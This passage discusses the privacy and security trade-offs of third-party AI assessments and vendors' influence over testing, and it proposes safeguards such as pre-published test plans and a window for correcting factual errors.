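Privacy is a serious concern if an assessor wants the training data, which may contain patients' records. It matters much less for a test on invented patients, or on outcome data that never leave the hospital. Security concerns depend on the product. Publishing the exact weaknesses of a fraud detector could help criminals avoid it, so the assessor might give the vendor 90 days to fix them before publishing. The risk is lower for a readmission score, because few patients would have a reason to manipulate it.

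Vendors complain that outsiders run poor tests, and sometimes they are right. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is still very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, says developers may choose the timing and depth of assessments most likely to produce meaningful results. But a vendor with that control can also avoid an unwelcome result. It would be fairer for the assessor to publish its plan before testing, give the vendor two weeks to correct factual errors in the draft report, and print any remaining objections beside the findings.
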